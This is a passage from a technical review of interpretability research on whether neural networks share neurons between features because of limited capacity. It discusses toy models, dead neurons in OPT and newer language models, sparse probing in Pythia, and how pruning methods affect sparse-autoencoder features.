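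How far w_1 must turn before the gain from separating the features exceeds the penalty depends on p. With λ = 0.001 and p = 0.05, the threshold is about half a degree, so almost any weight left on the idle neuron would be enough to separate them, as the reader predicted. With the same λ and p = 0.0001, the threshold is more than 75°, so features this rare would probably stay together, as Lecomte expected. Sharing then raises the loss slightly even though idle neurons are available, so this case would also count against the trade-off. But the calculation starts from an existing pair and does not show how often training would produce one.

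In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) had already trained networks on features that do occur together. They used 512 features, each present with probability 1/64, so an average input contained eight. A fixed random matrix compressed the features to 64 numbers. They trained a layer of 1,024 ReLU neurons and a final linear layer to recover the 512 original values from these numbers. They then presented each feature on its own and called a neuron monosemantic if more than 99.9% of its total response came from one feature.

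Networks trained with different learning rates (the size of each training step) reached the same loss but had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 features had one monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and the other four had neurons that narrowly missed the threshold. At low rates, many neurons were polysemantic, and most of those responded to most of the features. Starting the biases near −1 instead of 0 produced highly monosemantic networks at every learning rate Jermyn and colleagues tried.

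A shortage of neurons cannot explain the polysemantic networks here, because a network of the same size solved the task equally well with separate neurons. Features also shared neurons even though they often occurred together. However, the experiment still involves a shortage in the input, because the neurons receive 512 features already mixed into 64 numbers. Even the most monosemantic networks kept about 64 neurons that responded to many features. The losses were also not equal on every task. When the networks had to compute absolute values, those with more monosemantic neurons had lower losses.

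### Sharing that saves energy

In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) varied which values of two variables could occur together, again with more neurons than variables. Their basic network must reconstruct the variables exactly, with no negative activations. Among the networks that do so, they looked for the one with the least energy, defined as the average squared activation plus a penalty on squared weights.

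A neuron that would otherwise have negative activations needs a positive bias, which adds to the energy. Suppose two uncorrelated variables each range from −1 to 1 with an average of zero. Separate neurons need a bias of 1 each, which adds 1² + 1² = 2 to the energy. A mixed neuron, which responds to the sum of the variables, needs a bias of 2 if both can be −1 at the same time. This adds 2² = 4, so separate neurons use less energy. But if the sum never falls below −1, the mixed neuron needs a bias of only 1, which adds 1, so mixing uses less energy. Neither result depends on the number of spare neurons.

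Dorrell and colleagues proved an exact condition for when the best linear network keeps each variable on separate neurons. The condition depends on the outer edge of the data, and in one experiment removing a single data point changed the best solution from separate to mixed neurons. In nonlinear networks, making the variables dependent by removing combinations of extreme values caused much more mixing than adding correlations that left every combination possible.

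This supports the reader's objection, because neurons separate when the missing combinations are put back. But Dorrell and colleagues also found that networks ignore very rare combinations if they can give up some accuracy to save energy, which supports Lecomte's reply. Neither result is a direct test, since these variables are mostly quantities that are always present, such as a position, rather than features that are usually absent. The mixing also arises because it is the best solution to the training problem, not by accident from the starting weights, so it is another way for neurons to be shared without a shortage of neurons.

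Co-occurrence can also have the opposite effect. According to *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026), the latents of an SAE become more polysemantic when features co-occur more often. This happens because the SAE must reconstruct activations accurately under a limit on how much information its latents carry, so the result does not show how co-occurrence affects the neurons of the original network.

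*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) cites Lecomte and colleagues but uses "incidental" in a different sense. Its "incidental interference" arises when features share dimensions because they rarely occur together. The paper describes this as a compression trick, which makes it a response to limited capacity. It contrasts this with structural interference, where features share dimensions because they are related. For instance, the days of the week may lie in a common subspace that represents their order. Only incidental sharing in the original sense, chance overlap in a layer with enough neurons, counts against the pure capacity explanation.

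### The number of shared solutions

In *Superposition Without Compression*, a short post he described as rough musings, Butterworth (2025) gives a more general reason to expect features to share neurons without a shortage of capacity. He objects to inferring from polysemantic neurons that a network is too small. He argues that solutions with separate features make up a tiny fraction of all low-loss solutions, so training would probably end in a shared solution even if the network had ample capacity.

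Suppose that each feature in the network of Lecomte and colleagues has a single weight of 1 or −1, and that no two features have the same neuron and the same sign. Every such arrangement reproduces the inputs without error, and the arrangements can be counted exactly. With 256 features and 256 neurons, fewer than one in 10⁷⁵ of them gives every feature its own neuron. With 4,096 neurons, about one in 60 does. So shared solutions do far outnumber fully separated ones. With n features and m neurons, an arrangement picked at random has about n²/4m shared neurons, the same number that training produces.

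An arrangement counts as shared if even one of its neurons is shared, so the count makes sharing sound more extensive than it is. With 4,096 neurons, a typical arrangement has only eight features that share a neuron and 248 that don't. The number of solutions also doesn't determine which solution training reaches. Jermyn and colleagues moved their networks from mostly shared to mostly separate neurons by changing the learning rate or the starting biases, neither of which changes the set of solutions.

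Lucius Bushnaq replied to Butterworth that the post seemed to equate superposition with polysemanticity. Butterworth said he would read further and update the post. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* observes that many researchers and grantmakers treat the two as the same thing, and quotes a glossary by Neel Nanda that uses the case of rotated features to distinguish them.

Counting solutions gives different results for polysemantic neurons and for overlapping directions. Without the L1 penalty, and with features that sometimes occur together, Lecomte's network can reproduce every input exactly only if its feature directions are all perpendicular and of length 1. Any rotation of such a set also works, and almost every rotation gives each neuron a non-zero weight for several features. Nearly all solutions therefore have polysemantic neurons, but none has overlapping directions.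 Butterworth's argument is sound for this network only if it concerns neurons rather than superposition. The argument is stronger when features never occur together, because directions at any angle from 90° to 180° then work and most solutions have overlapping directions.

### Chance sharing in large networks

These models prove that features can share neurons without a shortage of neurons. But the models are all small and their designers chose the features, so they do not prove that such sharing is common in language models. Lecomte and colleagues ask whether most polysemanticity in real networks is necessary or incidental, and whether the trained weights alone are enough to tell. Shi and colleagues accept the mechanism in these simplified settings, but point out that polysemantic responses alone do not show what caused them.

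The formula n²/4m does not apply directly to language models. It requires the number of features, which nobody knows for these models, and it assumes at least as many neurons as features. It also relies on negative activations to distinguish two features that share a neuron, and ReLU neurons have none. Lecomte and colleagues suggest that context could distinguish the features instead if they never occur in the same kind of text, but the derivation above does not cover that case.

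Even so, collisions between opposite signs can explain only a limited amount of sharing. In the model, the fraction of neurons that share is n²/4m², which is at most one quarter when m is at least n, and no neuron has more than two features. Bricken and colleagues found a neuron in a small language model that responds to four kinds of text. If those are four separate features, such collisions cannot explain that neuron.

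Lecomte and colleagues propose an experiment that could identify incidental cases in a trained network. One would copy a polysemantic neuron, halve the outgoing weights of both copies so that later layers receive the same total, add a little noise to the incoming weights, and continue training. If the sharing was incidental, each copy might take over one of the features. They offer this as a possible way to remove incidental polysemanticity but do not report trying it. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, they call for measuring how much performance a network would lose if its neurons were less polysemantic, which would show how much of the sharing is avoidable.

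## Dead neurons in language models

A dead neuron is one whose activation is zero on every input in a large sample. If a layer of a language model had many dead neurons while some of its other neurons each represented several unrelated features, the model would resemble the small networks of Lecomte and colleagues on a much larger scale. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) counts dead neurons in OPT, a family of language models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters (weights and biases).

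OPT's MLP neurons use the ReLU, so an inactive neuron has an activation of exactly zero. Voita and colleagues ran the models on more than 20 million tokens (words and word fragments) of varied text, including Wikipedia, Reddit, mathematics problems, code, legal texts, medical abstracts and European Parliament proceedings.

In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70% of the 36,864 neurons were dead, meaning they never activated. All the dead neurons were in the first half of the network. Larger models had more dead neurons, and their remaining neurons activated less often. In the layers with the most dead neurons, the remaining neurons also activated least often.

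### What the living neurons respond to

For each living neuron in the first half of the network, Voita and colleagues counted how many different tokens it takes to account for 95% of its activations. In the largest models, one to five tokens were enough for a substantial share of neurons. Some of these neurons are token detectors, which activate at least 95% of the time when one of their tokens appears and rarely otherwise. The largest model has 5,351 of them. A detector's tokens are usually forms of the same word, such as "school", "School" and "schools".

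However, token detectors make up less than 0.5% of the about 1.2 million neurons in the first half of the largest model. Even if three quarters of those neurons were dead, detectors would be less than 2% of the living ones. The other living neurons respond to more tokens, or to a few tokens but only in certain contexts.

A neuron that responds to many tokens is not necessarily shared between features, because one feature can cover many tokens. A neuron that detects French text, for example, would activate on thousands of words. Voita and colleagues also found neurons that activate at certain positions in a text, whatever the words are. A neuron that responds to only two tokens would be polysemantic if those tokens had nothing in common. The counts therefore show that dead neurons exist alongside neurons with narrow and broad responses, but not how many of the broad ones combine unrelated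 features. Some probably do, since polysemantic neurons are common in other language models.

### Few concepts per neuron

Voita and colleagues favor a capacity explanation. They suggest that early layers mostly encode shallow patterns, such as particular words, and that there are few enough of these for a wide layer to dedicate neurons to them. Later layers encode finer distinctions of meaning, and there are too many of these to have dedicated neurons. Larger models have more neurons, so they have more dedicated neurons and more dead ones.

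If this is right, the argument from spare capacity fails for OPT, because the idle neurons and the shared neurons are in different layers. But then the live neurons in layers with many dead ones should each represent a single feature. The token detectors fit this prediction. The neurons that respond to many tokens fit it only if each represents one broad feature, which nobody has established. If many of them are polysemantic, features are sharing neurons in a layer where thousands of neurons are unused.

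The detectors also cover surprisingly few tokens for a layer with so many idle neurons. OPT has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, but the detectors in any one layer of the largest model cover at most about 1,500. Across all layers they cover more than 10,000, because each layer mostly detects tokens that the layers below it do not. One possible reason for the low coverage within a layer is that the residual stream already carries the current token's identity, so many detectors would add nothing useful. If so, the number of idle neurons depends on which detectors would lower the loss, not just on how many patterns there are to detect.

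A stronger objection comes from the 350-million-parameter OPT model, which has no dead neurons. Its neurons also lack the narrow responses found in the other OPT models. Voita and colleagues point out that this model applies layer normalisation after each attention and MLP block, whereas the others apply it before. The ratio of concepts to neurons cannot easily explain the exception, because both smaller and larger models follow the usual pattern. A minor design choice therefore seems able to determine whether a network has any dead neurons.

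### Heavily shared neurons in Pythia

Better evidence of sharing in early layers comes from a different family of models. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used sparse probing, which trains a simple classifier to detect a feature from the activations of at most k neurons. If a classifier with k = 1 succeeds, one neuron is enough to detect the feature in the test data.

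One set of tests used 21 compound terms, such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that activate when the two words appear together but not when either appears with a different word. Many neurons passed this test almost perfectly. On a wider range of text, however, the same neurons also activated for a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

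A network can still identify a phrase from such neurons by combining several of them. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that all respond to "social security" but share few other triggers. None of the three identifies the phrase reliably alone, but the sum of their activations separates it almost perfectly from the other word combinations in the test. A layer can represent very many phrases this way, since even 100 neurons form 161,700 different groups of three.

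Gurnee and colleagues compared individual neurons with random directions in the same layer to test whether the mixed responses came only from rotated directions. The best neurons predicted the compound terms better than the best random directions, so the neuron axes have a special role. The weights also provide indirect evidence of superposition. In about the first quarter of the layers, neurons tend to have large incoming weights and strongly negative biases, a combination that toy models use to store many features in few dimensions.

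The two studies differ on how many features an early layer has to represent. Voita and colleagues consider shallow patterns few enough to list, while Gurnee and colleagues expect a very large number of useful phrases. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token sequences, although only a small fraction are worth detecting. The two groups also place dedicated neurons in different parts of the network. In Pythia, the neurons that seem to have a single meaning are mostly in the middle layers and respond to broad contexts, such as French text or code in the Go programming language.

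### Why the two findings do not combine

The dead neurons of OPT and the shared neurons of Pythia do not add up to a counterexample, because they belong to different networks. Perhaps few neurons in Pythia's early layers are idle, and perhaps OPT's living neurons are less mixed than Pythia's. The families differ in several ways that could matter:

- OPT uses the ReLU, while Pythia uses a smoother function called GELU.
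- In Pythia, each layer's attention and MLP blocks work in parallel, while in OPT the MLP block follows the attention block.
- The largest Pythia model in the study is about a tenth the size of the largest OPT model.

Even models from one family can have very different numbers of dead neurons, as the 350-million-parameter OPT model does compared with other OPT models. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one model family, and they do not rule out that their results are specific to it. Researchers could test this by probing OPT's early layers for compound terms or by counting nearly inactive neurons in Pythia.

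Even if one layer had both dead and heavily shared neurons, the sharing might cause very little interference. Gurnee and colleagues note that phrases of a given length are mutually exclusive, since only one can end at each token. Such a layer would refute the pure capacity explanation as a claim about neurons, but it would not refute the trade-off between dropping features and tolerating interference.

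### Patterns too rare for the sample

A neuron that never activates in a sample may still have a function. Suppose a neuron detects a pattern that occurs on average once in 100 million tokens. It has an 82% chance of staying inactive throughout a random sample of 20 million tokens. But OPT's training text contained 180 billion tokens, so the neuron would have had about 1,800 occasions to activate during training. The neuron is even more likely to stay inactive if the sample leaves out the kind of text that contains the pattern, such as text in a particular language.

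A neuron that appears dead may respond to a pattern too rare to occur in the sample, and no finite sample can fully exclude this. Voita and colleagues recognise this possibility and argue that it would support their explanation, since a neuron reserved for a very rare pattern is a dedicated neuron. It would also weaken the argument from spare capacity, because such a neuron is not idle.

A larger sample can reveal activations that a smaller one misses. Gurnee and colleagues first used 300 million tokens to examine the neuron that responds to "prime factors". On 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were for part of German words beginning with "Schönhe", a pattern missing from their original description of the neuron. Small samples cause the same problem for SAEs, where rare latents often look dead within a single training batch, according to *Feature Starvation as Geometric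 Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

### Activations that never reach zero

Most current language models use GELU or a similar function, SiLU, instead of the ReLU. Both multiply a neuron's total input x by a number between 0 and 1 that increases with x. This number is the probability that a random value from a standard normal distribution is below x for GELU, and 1/(1 + e^(−x)) for SiLU. Strongly negative inputs therefore produce small negative activations instead of exact zeros, so by the strict definition these models have practically no dead neurons.

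Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, used a looser definition for such models, counting a neuron as dead if its activation stayed between −0.1 and 0.1 on every input. This allows comparisons between models, but the threshold is stricter for SiLU than for GELU. If a neuron's total input is always −3, its activation is about −0.004 with GELU, which counts as dead, and about −0.14 with SiLU, which counts as alive, even though the neuron carries no information in either case. How much an activation of 0.1 matters also depends on the weights that later layers apply to it.

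Counting dead neurons misses other kinds of spare capacity. Two neurons that always respond alike are both active, but one may be redundant. Singh and Sajjad found 907,352 pairs of neurons with a correlation above 0.8 in Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, compared with 21,644 in the larger Llama-2-7B.

A network that activates only 10 of its 100 neurons on each input may have no dead neurons, because different inputs can activate different ones. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) measured what share of activations they could set to zero on each input while keeping at least 99% of a model's accuracy. This share tended to increase with model size in the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. That resembles the trend in OPT, but it doesn't show that larger versions of these models have more dead neurons.

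### Counts in more recent models

Singh and Sajjad examined the first, a middle and the last layer of several models on five collections of text. In the first layer, 23% of neurons were dead in OPT-6.7B and 21.5% were nearly inactive in Phi-2, which uses GELU. The figure was at most 0.05% in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B and zero in two Qwen 2.5 models, all of which use SiLU. The middle and last layers had almost no dead neurons in any model. Singh and Sajjad suggest that SiLU explains the low counts. The threshold for counting a neuron as inactive may also explain part of the difference, since it is harder for SiLU neurons to meet.

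Dead neurons also occur in recent language models. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters, ReLU activations and an L1 penalty on its activations. More than 30% of its neurons were inactive throughout a training step of about a million tokens. With SiLU instead of ReLU and no penalty, no activations were exactly zero. A million tokens is a small sample, so the 30% may include neurons that activate only on rare inputs.

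Cetin and colleagues almost eliminated the dead neurons by repeatedly moving their incoming weights towards new random values during training. The final loss was 2.298 with this treatment and 2.297 without it, and average accuracy on seven tasks was 46.6% with it and 46.2% without. Reviving nearly a third of the neurons therefore made little difference to performance, at least with the penalty still in place.

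Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026), in *Aurora*, looked for dead neurons in two recent models with published weights. Both models' developers had trained them with Muon, an increasingly popular optimizer (a procedure for turning gradients into weight changes). Dewulf and colleagues kept the weights fixed and calculated the updates Muon would make. They counted a neuron as dead if it would receive very small updates and its typical activation was less than 5% of the median for its layer.

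In Rnj-1, a model with 8.3 billion parameters, about 5,630 of 524,288 neurons (1.1%) met this definition. Most were in early layers, as in OPT. Laguna-XS.2 is a mixture-of-experts model, so most of its layers have many small MLPs, only a few of which process each token. Its first layer instead has an ordinary MLP, in which about 2,340 of 8,192 neurons (28.6%) were dead.

| Model | Definition of dead | Share of neurons |
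|---|---|---|
| OPT-66B | Zero on more than 20 million tokens | Over 70% in some early layers |
| OPT-6.7B | Zero on five collections of text | 23% in the first layer |
| Phi-2 | Always between −0.1 and 0.1 | 21.5% in the first layer |
| Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B | Always between −0.1 and 0.1 | At most 0.05% in the first layer |
| Qwen 2.5 (3B and 7B) | Always between −0.1 and 0.1 | 0% in the first layer |
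| 1.5B ReLU model with an L1 penalty | Zero on about a million tokens | Over 30% on average |
| Rnj-1 | Very small updates and weak activations | 1.1% overall |
| Laguna-XS.2 | Very small updates and weak activations | 28.6% in the first layer |

We can't infer a trend over time from these figures because the definitions differ. The figures do show that the number of dead neurons varies widely between models and that size alone does not determine it. Dewulf and colleagues attribute the dead neurons to the optimizer Muon, which can give some neurons persistently small updates, but Muon cannot be the only cause, because OPT's developers used a different optimizer.

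In both models, nearly the same neurons were dead on web text, mathematics and computer code. This makes it less likely that the dead neurons specialise in one of these kinds of text, though they could still detect something rare in all of them. Dewulf and colleagues call their results preliminary, because small updates in a finished model can also mean that a neuron has already learned a stable feature. They did not test whether the living neurons in the same layers were polysemantic. The first layer of Laguna-XS.2 would be a good place to test this, since more than a quarter of its neurons appear to be dead.

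## Networks that keep working after most weights are removed

Many language models have few dead neurons, but engineers can often set a large share of a trained network's weights to zero with little loss of accuracy. This is called pruning, and the share of weights that can be removed this way is the network's prunable fraction. In some image classifiers it exceeds 90%. A network that works with so few of its weights seems to have plenty of room to represent each feature with its own neuron.

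### How to choose the weights

The simplest method, magnitude pruning, removes the weights closest to zero. Han and colleagues (2015), in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, combined it with retraining. They trained a network, deleted every weight below a threshold and retrained the remaining weights, then repeated the last two steps. This reduced AlexNet, an image classifier, from 61 million weights to 6.7 million, and the larger VGG-16 from 138 million to 10.3 million, with no loss of accuracy. Without retraining, they could delete only about half of AlexNet's weights before accuracy fell. In VGG-16, the two largest layers kept about 4% of their weights, while the first layer kept 58%.

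Retraining a large language model takes a lot of compute, and magnitude pruning works badly without it. *SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) reports that magnitude pruning preserved the accuracy of OPT-175B only up to 10% sparsity (the share of weights removed) and failed completely beyond 30%. One reason is that magnitude pruning removes small weights, and a small weight can have a large effect if its input is large.

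Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, therefore multiply the size of each weight by the typical size of its input. Their method, Wanda, gives the weight from input j to neuron i the score

S_ij = |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖

where ‖X_j‖ is the square root of the sum of squares of input j over a sample of text. Wanda deletes the same share of weights from every neuron, starting with the lowest scores, and leaves the other weights unchanged.

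SparseGPT, the method of Frantar and Alistarh, also adjusts the remaining weights to make up for each deletion. Let Σ be a table of the average products of every pair of inputs to the layer. If the method deletes weight w_q and corrects the others as well as possible, the neuron's output changes by an average squared amount of

ε_q = w_q² / [Σ⁻¹]_qq

where Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of Σ. SparseGPT deletes the weights with the smallest ε_q. To make this fast enough for very large models, it selects weights in blocks of 128 inputs and corrects only the weights it has not yet processed.

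A neuron with two inputs shows how the methods differ. Suppose its output is 0.5x_1 + x_2. The average of x_1² is 16, the average of x_2² is 1, and the average of x_1x_2 is 3.2, so the inputs tend to rise and fall together. Each method must delete one of the two weights.

| Method | Weights before | Weights after | Average squared change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude pruning | 0.5 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 4 |
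| Wanda | 0.5 and 1 | 0.5 and 0 | 1 |
| SparseGPT | 0.5 and 1 | 0.7 and 0 | 0.36 |

Magnitude pruning deletes the weight of 0.5, although its input is much larger. Wanda multiplies each weight by the size of its input, which gives 0.5 × 4 = 2 and 1 × 1 = 1, so it deletes the weight of 1. SparseGPT deletes the same weight as Wanda but raises the remaining weight from 0.5 to 0.7, because x_1 carries much of the information in x_2.

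Sun and colleagues removed half the weights of several LLaMA language models without retraining and measured average accuracy on seven tasks. The 7-billion-parameter model fell from 60.0% to 54.2% with Wanda, 54.9% with SparseGPT and 46.9% with magnitude pruning. The 65-billion-parameter model started at 67.0% and kept almost all of its accuracy with Wanda (66.7%) and SparseGPT (66.3%), but fell to 62.7% with magnitude pruning. Frantar and Alistarh also found that larger models lose less. They removed up to 60% of the weights of OPT-175B, more than 100 billion, with only a minor loss of accuracy.

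### What a prunable fraction measures

A prunable fraction is the share of a network's weights that can be removed while the network still computes a function it has already learned, on the data used for the test. It depends on the pruning method as well as the network. For OPT-175B, it is about 10% with magnitude pruning and about 60% with SparseGPT.

A weight can be removable even if the network was using it. In the example above, the deleted weight of 1 affected the output, and SparseGPT could delete it with little harm only because a change to another weight made up for most of that effect. Retraining can make up for much larger removals. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, removed half the neurons and a fifth of the residual-stream dimensions from Llama-3.2-1B and retrained it on Python code. At first, the model did better if they had removed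 the parts with the smallest estimated effect on the loss than if they had removed parts at random. After about 5,000 steps, the difference had almost disappeared (a loss of about 1.300 compared with 1.301 for random removal). If a network can recover from losing a random half of its neurons, its recovery does not show that those neurons were unused.

Weights that are unnecessary on one test can matter on another. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training* (2026) introduces Deletion Tuning, which teaches a language model new tasks only by choosing which weights to set to zero in one part of each MLP. For the largest models tested, this worked as well on reasoning, specialist knowledge and using software tools as ordinary fine-tuning, which can change every weight. The paper presents the method as a way to learn new tasks while keeping old ones, so the deleted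 weights were largely unnecessary for the old tasks, even though removing them changed the model's behavior on the new ones.

The prunable fraction also does not show whether features share neurons. In the toy networks of Lecomte and colleagues, each feature ends up with a single non-zero weight. A network with 256 features and 256 neurons has 65,536 weights, and removing 99.6% of them has no effect because they are already zero. About 64 of its neurons still represent two features each. If every feature had its own neuron, the network would have the same number of non-zero weights and so the same prunable fraction.

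Separating two features that share a neuron requires another neuron, not just more connections. The pruning method Wanda keeps every neuron but reduces its inputs, so a language model that works after losing half its weights may still have no spare neurons. A different network could use the freed weights for a wider layer with more neurons.

### Interpretable units in a pruned image classifier

If spare weights contribute to concepts sharing neurons, removing those weights might make neurons easier to interpret. If weights are the scarce resource, removing them should instead force more concepts into each neuron. In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) tested both possibilities in ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photograph collection.

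In one experiment, researchers removed the smallest 20% of a network's weights, reset the rest to their values from early in training, and trained the network again. They repeated this, each time removing 20% of the remaining weights. Because training restarted from an early stage, the network had a chance to learn new representations for its smaller set of weights.

After each round, they examined 2,048 units in the last group of layers with a method called network dissection. This compares the parts of an image where a unit is most active with the parts people have labelled with a concept, such as a color, a texture or an object. A unit counts as interpretable if the overlap is more than 5% of the total area the two cover.

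Accuracy matched that of the original network through eight rounds of pruning, which left 16.8% of the weights (0.8⁸). The number of interpretable units and the number of concepts they detected also held steady through those rounds, then declined along with accuracy. Networks trained from three different random starts all behaved this way. With 89% of the weights removed, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70% of those still detected the same concept.

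Removing most of the weights therefore made the units neither easier nor harder to interpret. This counts against the idea that a shortage of weights causes sharing, because a network left with about a sixth of its weights should then have shown more sharing. The result leaves open whether a shortage of neurons causes sharing, because the method doesn't change the number of neurons. Frankle and Bau suggest that removing whole filters, the groups of weights that each produce one unit's output, might have a different effect.

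The measure also does not count shared neurons directly. A unit that detects both dogs and cars can count as interpretable because of its response to dogs alone. The number of interpretable units could therefore stay constant while the number of concepts each unit responds to changes somewhat.

### Feature directions in pruned language models

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) allow a test that does not depend on individual neurons. In *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026) applied SAEs trained on intact language models to pruned versions of the same models, without retraining the SAEs or the models. They removed half the weights from four models with 70 million to 9 billion parameters, and also tested Gemma-2-2b with 25% and 40% removed. If an SAE still reconstructs the pruned model's activations well, those activations still lie largely along the feature directions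 the SAE learned from the intact model.

Suppose pruning changes a layer's weights by ΔW. For an input x, the layer's output then changes by ΔWx. Gupte and colleagues call the average squared length of this change the perturbation energy:

ε² = E‖ΔWx‖² = tr(ΔW Σ ΔWᵀ)

Here E is the average over inputs, Σ is the table of average products used by SparseGPT, and tr is the sum of a table's diagonal entries. In the example with two inputs, the formula gives 4, 1 and 0.36 from the table. A change to the weights alters the output most when it affects directions in which the inputs are large.

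Perturbation energy bounds the damage pruning can do to an SAE. If a change in the SAE's input changes its output by at most L times as much, then pruning raises its root-mean-square reconstruction error by at most (1 + L)ε, because the activation moves by ΔWx and the SAE's reconstruction moves by at most L times that distance.

The three pruning methods differ in how closely they approximate this energy. Magnitude pruning ignores Σ, Wanda uses only its diagonal entries (the average square of each input), and SparseGPT uses all of Σ. As expected, the energies measured in Gemma-2-2b were lower for methods that use more of Σ. In its early layers, they were 57.4 for magnitude pruning, 31.9 for Wanda and 26.7 for SparseGPT.

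The next table gives the share of the variation in activations that the SAEs explained after each method removed half the weights, averaged over the layers tested.

| Model | Intact | Magnitude pruning | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.948 | 0.559 | 0.871 | 0.903 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.881 | 0.793 | 0.863 | 0.847 |
| Gemma-2-9b | 0.888 | 0.851 | 0.877 | 0.863 |
| Mistral-7b | 0.984 | 0.979 | 0.986 | 0.987 |

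Magnitude pruning did the most damage in every model, as the theory predicts. But in both Gemma models the SAEs performed better after Wanda than after SparseGPT, even though SparseGPT had the lower energy in Gemma-2-2b. A layer's energy also does not explain which layers are damaged most. The middle layers of Gemma-2-2b had the lowest energies and the greatest damage, which Gupte and colleagues attribute to changes that accumulate from earlier layers.

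The latents became less useful for controlling the model even where reconstruction remained good. One test switches off the latents for a concept and checks whether the model loses information about that concept but not about others. In Gemma-2-2b, the average score on this test fell about 27% with Wanda, from 0.045 to 0.033, while explained variation fell by only 2%. With magnitude pruning, the score fell to 0.013.

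Finding both removable weights and overlapping directions in these models does not refute a capacity explanation of the overlap. The SAEs find many more directions than the residual stream has dimensions, so the directions must overlap, and pruning leaves the number of dimensions unchanged. If the same overlapping directions still describe the activations after half the weights are gone, the deleted weights were not essential to that arrangement, and the directions are as crowded as before.

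The flexibility of SAEs may also partly explain why an SAE scores well on a pruned model. In Shi and colleagues' survey, nearly random SAEs scored close to trained ones.

### How much was really spare

Some of the weights removed from these smaller models were needed. After Gupte and colleagues removed half of Gemma-2-2b's weights, its perplexity, which measures uncertainty about the next token, was 212 with Wanda and 141 with SparseGPT. A perplexity of 212 corresponds to a choice between 212 equally likely tokens. The pruned model therefore predicted text poorly, even though the SAEs still described its activations well.

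Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, measured similar damage in Llama 3.2 1B. Its perplexity rose from 17.7 to 53.1 when they removed half the weights with Wanda, and to 2,583 when they used magnitude pruning. If such models must still predict ordinary text well, well under half of their weights can be removed.

Borobia and colleagues also trained new SAEs on the pruned models, so they didn't have to assume that the old directions still applied. They counted an original latent as surviving if it and a latent in the new SAE were each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. When Wanda removed 30% of the weights in Gemma 3 1B, 67% of the latents survived, and when it removed half, 31% survived. In Llama 3.2 1B, 71% survived when half the weights were removed.

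These figures are hard to interpret because SAEs vary so much between training runs. When Borobia and colleagues trained two SAEs on the same model from different random starting weights, fewer than 4% of the latents matched. They use this as a baseline and argue that the much higher survival rates reflect the effects of pruning. But the SAEs they compared before and after pruning had the same starting weights, so some of the agreement may come from the shared start rather than from features that survived. A better baseline would compare two SAEs with the same starting weights, trained on slightly different activations from the intact model.

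The same problem affects their most striking result, that rarely active latents survive much better than frequently active ones. After magnitude pruning removed 30% of Gemma 3 1B's weights, 76% of the rarest fifth of latents survived, compared with only 15% of the most active fifth. Borobia and colleagues suggest that pruning is more likely to disturb frequent features because they depend on weights shared by many features. Rare latents may also survive because they receive fewer updates during training and so stay closer to the starting point that both SAEs share.

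Whether a latent survived did not predict how important it was either. Switching off one of the 100 best-matched latents changed the model's output by almost the same amount as switching off one of the 100 worst-matched ones, with a difference of at most 1.2% in any of the three models.

### Subtasks that share neurons in some networks but not others

Michaud and colleagues studied sharing between tasks that have nothing in common. They trained small networks to compute parity, which is whether a group of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Six simple subtasks each used a different group of three bits. Two harder subtasks, A and B, each combined three of the simple ones and so used nine bits. A and B had no bits in common, and additional input bits indicated which subtask to perform.

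They then removed whole neurons, starting with those that mattered least to A, and briefly retrained the network on A to restore its accuracy. In some networks, removing as many neurons as possible while keeping accuracy on A also permanently destroyed the ability to perform B. In others, brief retraining recovered part of that ability, so the remaining neurons must have preserved some of what the network used for B. Some neurons were important to subtasks from both groups.

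The outcome varied widely even between networks of the same width, depending on the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. The course of training must therefore explain at least part of the sharing, as in the experiments of Jermyn and colleagues.

Those networks also used more neurons for A than it required. Michaud and colleagues trained them further on A with a penalty that pushes all the weights of a neuron towards zero together, and could then remove more neurons without harming performance on A. This extra training left out B, however, so it does not show that one network could have used entirely separate neurons for the two subtasks.

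No training example required A and B at the same time, so the sharing may have had no downside. If so, the experiment is evidence against the pure capacity explanation but not against the trade-off behind it.

### New tasks in pruned weights

If removable weights are spare capacity, a network should be able to use them for something else. Mallya and Lazebnik (2017) tested this in *PackNet* with VGG-16. They trained the network on ImageNet, set the smallest 75% of its weights to zero, then retrained the rest and froze them. Next, they trained the zeroed weights on a new task, such as recognising bird species. They repeated the process on these newly trained weights, freeing 75% of them for another task.

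Initially deleting 75% of the weights raised the error on ImageNet from 28.4% to 30.9%, and adding tasks did not raise it further. The table compares the network's error on three added tasks with the error from training only a new output layer and from training a separate network for each task.

| Task | New output layer only | Pruned weights | Separate network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 36.8% | 25.0% | 22.6% |
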